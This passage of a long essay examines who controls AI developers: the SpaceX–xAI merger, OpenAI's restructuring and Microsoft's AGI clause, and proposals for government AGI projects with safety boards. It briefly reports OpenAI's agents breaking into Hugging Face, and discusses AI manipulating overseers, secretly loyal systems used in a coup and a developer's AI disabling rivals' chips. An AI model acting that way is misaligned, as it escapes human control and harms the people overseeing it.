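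On 2 February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI, which had bought the social network X a year earlier. The deal valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion, about a fifth of which was xAI. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other companies. SpaceX could support xAI with income from launches and satellites.

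SpaceX's takeover of xAI changed the developer's ownership and legal form. xAI's investors received SpaceX shares in place of their own, and xAI became part of a Texas corporation that was preparing to sell shares to the public. Patel explains in *The $1.25 Trillion Deal That Skipped the Line* that SpaceX used a triangular merger, in which a subsidiary of the buyer merges with the target, to keep xAI's debts separate from its own.

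The deal did not change who was in control. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the two companies as already under common control, and Patel thinks this structure may have exempted the deal from federal merger review. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before the public offering. Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. investingLive (2026) gives his holdings as 93.6% of Class B and 12.3% of Class A, which implies that Class B had about nine-tenths of all the votes, so an investor who bought every Class A share could not have outvoted him. A SpaceX researcher who objected to a release would have no one above Musk to appeal to, whereas at Anthropic the founders have to agree among themselves and a trust elects most of the directors.

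The merger also gave Musk leverage over a competitor, Anthropic, which was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to the filing.

### Why researchers accept

A company that buys an AI developer outright usually inherits its obligations, but one that hires the staff and licenses the technology can choose which obligations to take on. Safeguards in the developer's charter therefore cover the team's later work only if the new employer also signs them. DeepMind's founders obtained such an agreement from Google because it needed their consent to buy the company. Inflection's researchers had a similar chance before they accepted Microsoft's offers, and some could probably have negotiated a say over releases. Microsoft owned whatever they built after they moved.

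The researchers also had good reasons to go. Suleyman had admitted that Inflection had not found an effective business model, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). According to evidence given to the CMA, the deal let the team continue its work on consumer AI with the money it needed. Their new division combined Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser, according to Inflection AI's *The new Inflection*, so Suleyman moved from a chatbot with few users to products used by a great many people. If he still cared about the purpose he had written down in 2023, he could do more to advance it at Microsoft.

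But his new influence came with his job, which he owed to Microsoft's chief executive. Fast Company Middle East reports that his pay included performance bonuses and shares vesting over ten years. This pay gives him a reason to stay if he loses an argument about a release, and a personal interest in the success of the products he would be asked to hold back.

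## 2024–2026: OpenAI's restructuring and Microsoft's rights

In December 2024, OpenAI's managers announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have kept only the powers of a minority shareholder.

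Investors had good reason to want OpenAI restructured. The 2019 structure capped their profits and gave control to directors who owed them no duty. In 2023 those directors dismissed the chief executive without consulting any investors.

### Opposition and the attorneys general

Musk was already suing OpenAI over its move away from charity, and in 2025 he bid $97.4 billion for it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Apple Accuses OpenAI Of Destroying Evidence In Trade Secret Suit*. That April, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI wrote in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles.

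By then OpenAI had changed the plan, announcing in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation but the profit caps would be removed. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to prompting by Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who had opened a review in October 2024.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could make demands of OpenAI because it was a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. No official had a similar role in protecting Inflection's public purpose when Microsoft hired its staff.

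Both agreed in October 2025 not to object, on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of them:

- Appointments: the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock, Class N. As long as it keeps the stock, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- Approval: the company needs the Foundation's written consent to sell itself, change its stated mission or, with some exceptions, issue new stock that votes on directors.
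- Safety: on safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' money. A Foundation committee can halt a model's release.
- Separate directors: the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and a second director had to do the same within a year.
- Resources: the company supplies the staff, research and models that the Foundation reasonably needs, without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
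- Notice: the Foundation tells the attorney general 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a weakening of its Class N rights.

The safety rule goes further than the law on public benefit corporations, which only requires directors to balance the mission against profit. But its scope depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. A decision to sell models to the Pentagon might count, or might be ordinary business. In Hart's terms, somebody holds the residual right to decide such cases, but outsiders cannot tell who, because the contract that gives the committee its approval right is also unpublished.

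The memorandum mainly gives the attorney general a right to information, not a veto over a change of control. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study one, and go to court if he thinks the directors are breaking their duties. The Foundation may also give up its Class N stock if its board chooses.

### Who owns OpenAI and who appoints its board

At the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, worth some $135 billion, and the Foundation about 26%, worth $130 billion. Employees and other investors held the rest, as Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) explains. Not For Private Gain compares the result with what came before:

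| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the company | A minority shareholder's powers | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Governing AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |

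Whether the nonprofit gained financially depends on how much profit OpenAI makes. Let C be the total profit at which every investor would have reached the cap. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have collected about 2% of profits up to C and everything above it. It now has a claim to about 26% of all profits. Leaving the warrant aside, the two arrangements pay the same when total profits reach about 1.3 times C. The new terms are better for the nonprofit below that point and worse above it. The caps existed for the case in which AGI made OpenAI enormously profitable, and the nonprofit probably gave up the most in that case. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the caps or the warrant for outsiders to calculate the loss.

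Microsoft's slightly larger stake doesn't let it appoint anyone. The Foundation would keep its power to appoint even if new investors reduced its stake to 1%, because that power comes from the Class N stock.

Both the Foundation and a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a director, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in twelve months. If votes follow the October 2025 stakes, these shareholders have 74% of the votes, but only 47% without Microsoft. To remove a director whom the Foundation wants to keep, they would therefore need Microsoft's support and about 84% of the other investors' votes. The Foundation would then choose the replacement, so the shareholders' power is a weak way to take over the board. However, a director who expected to lose such a vote might become more cautious about upsetting investors.

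### What Microsoft would lose when OpenAI reached AGI

Under the old structure, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft excluded AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights would end, and OpenAI could decline to sell AGI if the nonprofit thought that best for humanity. DeepMind's founders had wanted a similar arrangement with Google, in which Google would pay for the research without controlling the final result.

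The arrangement needed a definition of AGI, which OpenAI's Charter describes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This leaves room for dispute over, for example, whether physical work counts and whether a system outperforms a person if it does the job better but costs more.

A 2023 agreement defined AGI more specifically, according to documents reported by The Information. OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A popular chatbot might earn that much without being able to do most jobs, and OpenAI might never earn it from a more capable system that it held back for safety. This definition suited Microsoft, which would lose access only when OpenAI had technology valuable enough to pay the early investors in full. But it still left room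 for dispute, because whether a system could generate those profits is a forecast that nobody can check in the accounts.

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure in 2025 because their 2019 agreement effectively gave Microsoft a veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. This strengthened Microsoft's negotiating position. OpenAI (2025) announced a new contract with Microsoft on the day the restructuring was completed. Under the contract, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

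If the panel agreed that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would still lose its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, though payments would be spread over a longer period. It would also lose access to research methods, which it would otherwise keep until 2030. This access covered models meant only for research or for use inside OpenAI. Until the panel verified AGI or 2030 arrived, Microsoft could therefore have rights to models that OpenAI had decided not to release.

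### Why each company wanted a different date

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early because this could end its payments to Microsoft, which were 20% of its product revenue. Asianet Newsable gives OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 as $6.7 billion, and 20% of that is about $1.3 billion. At that rate, ending the payments a year sooner would have saved OpenAI more than $5 billion. Microsoft stood to gain from a later declaration and a stricter definition of AGI. Only OpenAI could start the process, so Microsoft relied on the panel's power to reject a declaration.

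OpenAI also had reasons to delay declaring that it had built AGI. It needed Microsoft's data centres, and a declaration would probably have drawn more attention from governments. Before 2025, employees and investors had reason to dislike a declaration, because the nonprofit could have kept AGI off the market. A declaration would therefore have reflected the bargaining between the companies as well as the technology, and outsiders would have found it hard to separate the two.

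The companies said in February 2026 that the definition and the process had not changed, but they dropped both two months later. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, says the talks arose from OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might break their contract. Amazon was planning to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft complained but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

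OpenAI (2026) published the amended terms on 27 April. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) points out that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce AGI, and that no panel would judge the claim.

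A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." The report, published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), adds that OpenAI had begun to wind down transfers of its most advanced research to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products. OpenAI therefore regained the freedom to find other sponsors and some control over its unreleased work.

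There is a good case for replacing the clause with dates, because no one can dispute when 2032 arrives and neither company now gains billions from calling a model AGI or denying that it is. But the Foundation lost the right to withhold AGI from Microsoft, and it probably cannot buy that right back. If OpenAI builds AGI before 2033 and turns it into a product, Microsoft can use it too. The Foundation's safety committee oversees OpenAI and the affiliates it controls, which do not include Microsoft. Neither company has explained publicly whether the committee could stop Microsoft from using a model it had already licensed.

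### Musk v. OpenAI

The amended contract came out on the day Musk's case went to trial. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and that he accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). If he had won, the court might have undone the restructuring that the attorneys general had just allowed.

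Much of the evidence concerned the struggles over control in 2017 and 2023, but two directors also testified about how the new structure worked. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter as saying that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no pushback. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's legal powers. Still, the attorneys general had fought to stop the nonprofit from becoming only a grantmaker.

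On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI had argued that he had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury thought he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once. According to Fortune, she said she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot".

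Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the verdict form did stop at the question of time. His chances look poor because appeal courts defer to juries on facts such as when a plaintiff learned of a problem, which is the reason experts give for their doubts in Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire*.

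The time limit on suing makes it hard for any donor to defend a charity's purpose. OpenAI moved away from its original form over several years, and each step looked modest compared with the next. A donor who sues at the first step has little harm to show, but waiting to see where the changes lead may use up the time allowed. The attorneys general can act without a donor's lawsuit, so in practice they are the Foundation's main outside check.

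### Directors on both boards

The power to appoint and dismiss directors is useful when the people who hold it are not the ones they might dismiss. After the restructuring, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Altman was on both, so he had a vote on who would supervise him. The attorneys general required directors on both boards to attend yearly training on their duties to each, but training can do little about this kind of conflict.

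A practical argument for sharing directors is that people who attend the company's meetings should know more about its plans than the 2023 board, which learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Kolter gets some of this benefit without a seat on the company's board, because he may attend its meetings and receives the information given to its directors. The attorneys general could have asked for the same arrangement for more directors.

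In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. Paul Christiano joined in September as a director of the Foundation only and a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to Stokel-Walker. This gave the Foundation its second director who was not also a company director, about seven weeks before the deadline. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026) reports that Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote when announcing his appointment that the risk of losing control of AI was already serious, and that most people could die if companies built superintelligence without much better ways to align it. He and Kolter can raise objections that their colleagues may find awkward, but the directors who sit on both boards still outnumber them.

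Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier plan, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she worries about the shared directors because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also says that outsiders can hardly judge how well such a company is governed, since the law requires it to publish so little.

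Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That was too strong even then, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman in 2023, though the reversal of that decision rather supports Weissman's point. Kolter's two delays also count against his claim. Not For Private Gain calls the settlement a substantial improvement on the first plan but found no sign, as of September 2026, that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also objects to the warrant, which gives the Foundation more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and so gives it a reason to tolerate haste for the sake of rapid growth.

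OpenAI defends the restructuring by arguing that the mission needs money and that the Foundation now has plenty. The Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and OpenAI says the stake and the warrant together should make the Foundation the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. The old nonprofit had little to spend. But the Foundation planned to give away only about $1 billion in the following year, and its wealth will help it judge whether a model is safe only if it hires people with that expertise.

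Dependence on sponsors limits even an independent board. In the 2025 contract, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, more than nine years of OpenAI's revenue at the mid-2026 rate. If the directors held back a major model, OpenAI would still have to pay for that computing. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI, which accounts for about 70% of its AI revenue, according to an estimate reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). Microsoft would therefore be reluctant to ruin OpenAI, but it has good reason to want OpenAI to keep growing. Amazon's funding gives OpenAI another supplier, but also another sponsor that wants it to grow.

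OpenAI has also been preparing to sell shares to the public, though by September 2026 it had reportedly postponed the sale until 2027. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive the listing. If bankers or investors asked the Foundation to accept weaker rights, the attorney general would get 21 days' notice. The Foundation's board would then have to vote on the request, and most of its members would also be directors of the company selling the shares.

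## 2014–2026: predictions and designs for a government-led project

Investors and suppliers sponsor today's leading AI developers, but a government could take their place. Nick Bostrom considered how this might happen in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on AI systems far more capable than people. Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, reproduces the main passage. Bostrom thought intelligence agencies were not looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone believed superintelligence was near. If prestigious scientists came to believe it was, the agencies would probably start watching the people working on it. A state could then promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress, taking it into public ownership or under direct command. Political leaders who took the danger seriously might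 also regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas.

A government would take over an AGI project for security reasons. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's guide to the fifth chapter of Bostrom's book, adds that strong international organisations might put the project under international control instead. Either outcome depends on somebody noticing the right project in time. Bostrom thought it would be fairly easy to follow the few best-funded projects but much harder to prevent all work on AI, since a researcher needed only a personal computer. The leading developers now need data centres costing billions, which a government would find hard to overlook. It could still misjudge how close the developers are to AGI, because it can observe data centres more easily than test results.

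Carrigan calls the passage politically naive because it assumes that technology companies are not already closely tied to national security. If he is right, a state may have less need to nationalise them, because it can get much of what it wants through contracts.

Bostrom also separated the sponsor's problem from the engineers' problem, according to a guide from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). A sponsor, possibly a government, has to make sure that the engineers it hires work in its interests. This is an ordinary principal–agent problem with ordinary remedies, such as paying managers in shares. The engineers have to make sure that a machine more intelligent than they are pursues the goals they intended. Bostrom calls this the control problem and considers it much harder.

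Nationalisation addresses only the sponsor's problem of controlling its developers. A state with perfectly obedient engineers could still build a machine that nobody controls, and their obedience might make this more likely. Bostrom notes that isolating an AI system from the outside world makes it less useful, which some sponsors may not tolerate. Developers may lose patience with tripwires, which shut a project down when the system shows a dangerous ability or behaviour. Sponsors and developers therefore both have some reason to weaken precautions, and engineers who must obey orders cannot stop a sponsor from doing so.

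### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more specific prediction in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, one chapter of a long essay, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an AGI investment fund at the same time. His argument has six premises:

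- Timing: AI will start to automate office work widely by 2027 or 2028, with superintelligence following by about 2030. Scientists and officials will come to agree that it is near, perhaps after AI hacks a critical system or helps a novice make a biological weapon.
- Military weight: superintelligence will make the existing American arsenal obsolete within years, and a lead of a few months could decide a war.
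- Security: a private company probably cannot stop China from stealing a model. That would take help from the intelligence services, physical protection for data centres and close monitoring of researchers.
- Command: no chief executive or nonprofit board should control such a weapon. Courts, elections and military discipline have restrained governments for centuries, whereas special governance structures at AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".
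- Safety: competing companies would rush, while a single project could use part of its lead to make its systems safe. Regulators would be too slow for a crisis that changed every week.
- Diplomacy: only a government can assemble an alliance and stop other countries from building dangerous systems.

Aschenbrenner expected the AI companies to agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts in a joint venture with the government and the owners of large data centres, rather than have soldiers seize their laboratories. The government might deal with the venture as the Pentagon deals with Boeing, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He noted that private companies would have an unusually large role for a project building a weapon of mass destruction, since they make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one. He also suggested that the Senate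 should confirm the project's main officials, because Congress had not known about the Manhattan Project.

Most of these premises support government involvement but don't show that there has to be a single project. He considers security almost sufficient by itself, and others share his concern. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argues that the government could provide strong security to several companies or require them to pay for it themselves. The premise about command supports public control over military use, which a government can also get through a contract.

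Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, promptly criticised Aschenbrenner's timetable for resting on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Something like the frightening demonstration he had predicted came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the laboratories did not merge, and that November Anthropic sold shares to the public. By late 2026 the government was acting more like a customer than the head of a joint project, with the Pentagon buying AI from several competing companies. These events do not refute Aschenbrenner, because his dates run to 2028.

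His prediction must also account for the fact that the companies employ most of the people who can run these models and build new ones. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) expects that the government's existing auditors would probably lack the deep technical expertise to check such a project. Researchers could therefore keep much of the real authority even after a government takeover.

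Aschenbrenner expected the government to be late and clumsy, and was not confident it would handle the safety decisions well. He preferred the project to start a couple of years early, to leave time to secure the laboratories and build a working organisation. That early period would also be the best time for researchers to bargain over the terms. He writes in a footnote that by the time a company has superintelligence, AI will have automated most of its staff's jobs, so a chief executive could seize power without their cooperation. A government that had taken over the company could ignore the staff just as easily.

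### Forms of state control

A government can affect deployment long before it owns a developer, and each form of control leaves researchers something different to refuse:

| Form | Who would decide on deployment | What researchers could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in purchase contracts | The company decides what to sell and release; the government decides how to use what it buys, within the contract | Work on the contract, if their employer tolerates it |
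| Security rules | The company, unless a rule requires official approval for release | Vetting and monitoring, but they would lose access to the work |
| Equity stake | The company's board; the state's influence depends on its votes | Whatever they could refuse before |
| Defense Production Act | The government decides what the company must supply to it; the company decides the rest | Their own work, by resigning; the company cannot refuse the order |
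| Joint venture or merged project | Officials and company leaders, as their agreement provides | Joining; leaving later may be harder |
| Full nationalisation | The government or a body it appoints | Their own work, by resigning where secrecy rules allow it; they may have to stay silent about why |

Security rules alone may weaken researchers' influence. Aschenbrenner expects them to involve extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and "reduced freedom to leave". A company could keep all its shares and formal decision-making rights while its staff lost the ability to resign for a competitor or talk to outside experts.

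Owning shares in an AI company may give a government less influence than the size of its stake implies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. If it bought half of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would have about 25% of the votes on general matters, compared with the founders' 50.1%. It would have no vote on the directors whom the trust elects. Like Microsoft, it could not appoint directors at OpenAI. To have influence that matched its stake, the government would need changes to the companies' charters. Owning shares would also give it a financial reason to favour a profitable release.

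The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the government can use it to make companies accept contracts and to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. If the government claimed enough chips for its own project, it might in effect ban large training runs elsewhere without nationalising any company. The Act's wording appears to allow this, but experts dispute whether the government could do it without approval from Congress or the courts.

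In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that an employer may not punish workers for refusing a task they reasonably fear will kill or seriously injure them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a similar right in an AGI project would let one contractor decline a task but would not stop the project. A researcher would also have to show that their fear was reasonable, which is harder when experts disagree about the risk and the danger is to the public rather than to the person refusing.

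### A board with the power to halt

Aschenbrenner complained that hardly anyone had worked out the checks and balances for a government project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a set of them, without taking a position on whether such a project is a good idea. The main check is a civilian-led board of technical experts whose power comes from an act of Congress. Unlike the physicists who advised the Interim Committee in 1945, these experts would be full members with binding votes.

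The model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety. Expertise in AI risk is harder to recognise. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and recommends looking for members in organisations such as METR and Redwood Research.

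The board would decide whether the project could train a large model at a new level of computing power, and whether it could use a finished model in its own research. Technical teams would need approval before and after the main stage of training, before internal deployment, and before giving a model access to more systems, data or computing power. Each time, they would have to present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the risk is below an agreed limit, and objectors would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board voted to approve.

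Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the size of the majority. If the board had five members and required two-thirds, approval would take four votes, so any two members could block the project. With no more than three members from the president's party, at least one member from outside the party would have to agree.

Ordinary staff would have a brief veto too. Any member of a technical team who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run by telling a single designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt might have to justify it within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, ending with the board. A saboteur might abuse this veto by pretending to be worried about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request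 a pause, but that might be too slow if a system improved itself within hours. Staff with less urgent objections could take them to a panel outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having someone else present the case.

The president could also order an immediate halt, but could not legally restart training without the board's approval. A sponsor can normally order its staff to continue. This restriction gives researchers who oppose a training run far more formal power than they have at any company.

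Political leaders would keep the strategic decisions, including how to use an approved model and, if the board halted the project, whether to tell China and whether to seek a treaty. The board could judge whether a model was reliable enough for a task such as military forecasting, but it would not help researchers who objected to the task itself. The Google employees who opposed classified work in 2026 would also have lost under these rules.

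Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can separate the two kinds of decision cleanly. Fear of a rival could make board members accept more risk without realising it. The paper therefore assigns intelligence on foreign progress to a separate body, so that people who want to build faster cannot exaggerate the threat. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

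The larger difficulty is that developers do not yet know how to make a convincing safety case for systems much more capable than today's. Applying the rules strictly would therefore delay AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that delay, but a government that had taken over the industry to beat China might not. Congress could change the law the first time the board held up an important model. The board's independence would also depend on who could dismiss its members, as well as who appointed them.

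### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson examined whether the United States and its allies should combine their AGI projects. They considered the effects on racing, security and the concentration of power, and reached a firm view only on the last.

A single project would have no Western competitor to race against. But teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could slow down several companies without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies examine each other's systems and may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

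The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could increase the American lead, leaving more time to pause before building superintelligence. However, China might respond by pooling its own efforts or blockading Taiwan, and bureaucracy might slow the new project. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it politically difficult to use its lead for a pause.

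A single project would give thieves fewer systems to attack and could draw on the state's best defences, but it would be a more tempting target. Suppose each of three separate laboratories has a 10% chance of having its model stolen, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If a merged project attracted attacks determined enough to raise its risk above 27%, the merger would make theft more likely. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger reason to try.

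A single project would almost certainly concentrate power. No competitor would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the rest of the world would probably get worse access to advanced AI. A small group could more easily keep the best systems for itself, or train them to be secretly loyal to it, and use them in a coup. The government could set limits on the project, but a monopoly could later abandon them, whereas companies have to compete to survive. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain. They put the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and people who think it is much higher may reasonably prefer one project that can stop development.

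They also reject Aschenbrenner's view that a government project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if revenue is more than twice the cost of building AGI, two developers can split the market and both profit. They suggest intermediate arrangements. A central project could train and test models, then share slightly less advanced ones with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could continue separately but would need a central body's approval to train much more capable systems.

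A merger would remove researchers' option of moving to a rival, which is what made the threat to leave by OpenAI's staff so effective in 2023. It would also make a joint refusal more powerful, if researchers could organise one, because no domestic competitor could take over the work as Palantir did on Project Maven.

### The debate in 2026

By mid-2026, nationalising AI was under active discussion in American politics. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) describes renewed calls for nationalisation after Anthropic judged its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release. It also mentions reports that senior Trump administration officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about government equity stakes or profit-sharing. Thierer calls these arrangements "soft" nationalisation and outright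 government ownership "hard" nationalisation, and opposes both.

He mainly argues that markets show which ideas work because many companies can try them. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would instead choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He also argues that government control of information technology would threaten free speech. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His argument is strongest against soft nationalisation as a way to share wealth, since taxes can do that too. It is weaker against calls for the state to take over a dangerous system, because people who want that may welcome slower innovation.

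Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, made the opposite case on 30 October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026). He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men should not control, and cites the warnings that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger gave that September. He also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, the bill would have regulators step in only if a model threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. He presents this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That goes too far, because a threshold for regulators does not make smaller harms lawful.

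Some readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he replied that the owners should get nothing, unlike the owners of the French companies nationalised in the 1980s, who received large payments. He sees the dispute as one about sovereignty and proposes the Defense Production Act as the legal means. But the powers Hastings-Woodhouse describes let the government direct contracts and supplies, not take ownership. The US Constitution also requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Nationalisation would give the administration of the day control of the models, including their military uses, but would not by itself give the public a say over deployment.

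Sam Altman has considered international alternatives. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, citing The Information, reports three scenarios from an internal OpenAI briefing:

- An international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency would audit models before release and check safety at every leading laboratory. Developers would keep their models, but could not release them unless they passed.
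- A joint laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics, would combine the main developers' research and supply models to the participating countries. Altman reportedly calls this the "Demis plan", after Hassabis.
- One developer would build AI that improves itself, become overwhelmingly powerful and "melt everyone else's GPUs", meaning the chips its rivals need. Its leaders would then decide on deployment for everybody.

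Altman reportedly favours the inspectorate and called the last outcome "terrible". The inspectorate would also suit OpenAI, because it would let the company stay in business, while a joint laboratory would absorb much of its research. The evidence is a second-hand account of a staff briefing, and even if accurate, it would not commit the company to anything.

A joint laboratory would have to decide how its member countries vote on releases. The United States has most of the leading companies, so it would probably oppose giving an equal vote to countries that contributed much less. A researcher who objected to a release would have no rival laboratory to join, but could appeal to several governments instead of one.

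## 2025–2026: how governments have used their power over AI companies

By late 2026 the United States had not nationalised any AI developer, but it had used lesser powers against Anthropic twice that year. In March the Pentagon shut the company out of defence work because it would not drop two restrictions on its Claude models. In June the Commerce Department sent an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. The government's other measures that year depended mostly on the companies' consent.

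### The Pentagon and Anthropic

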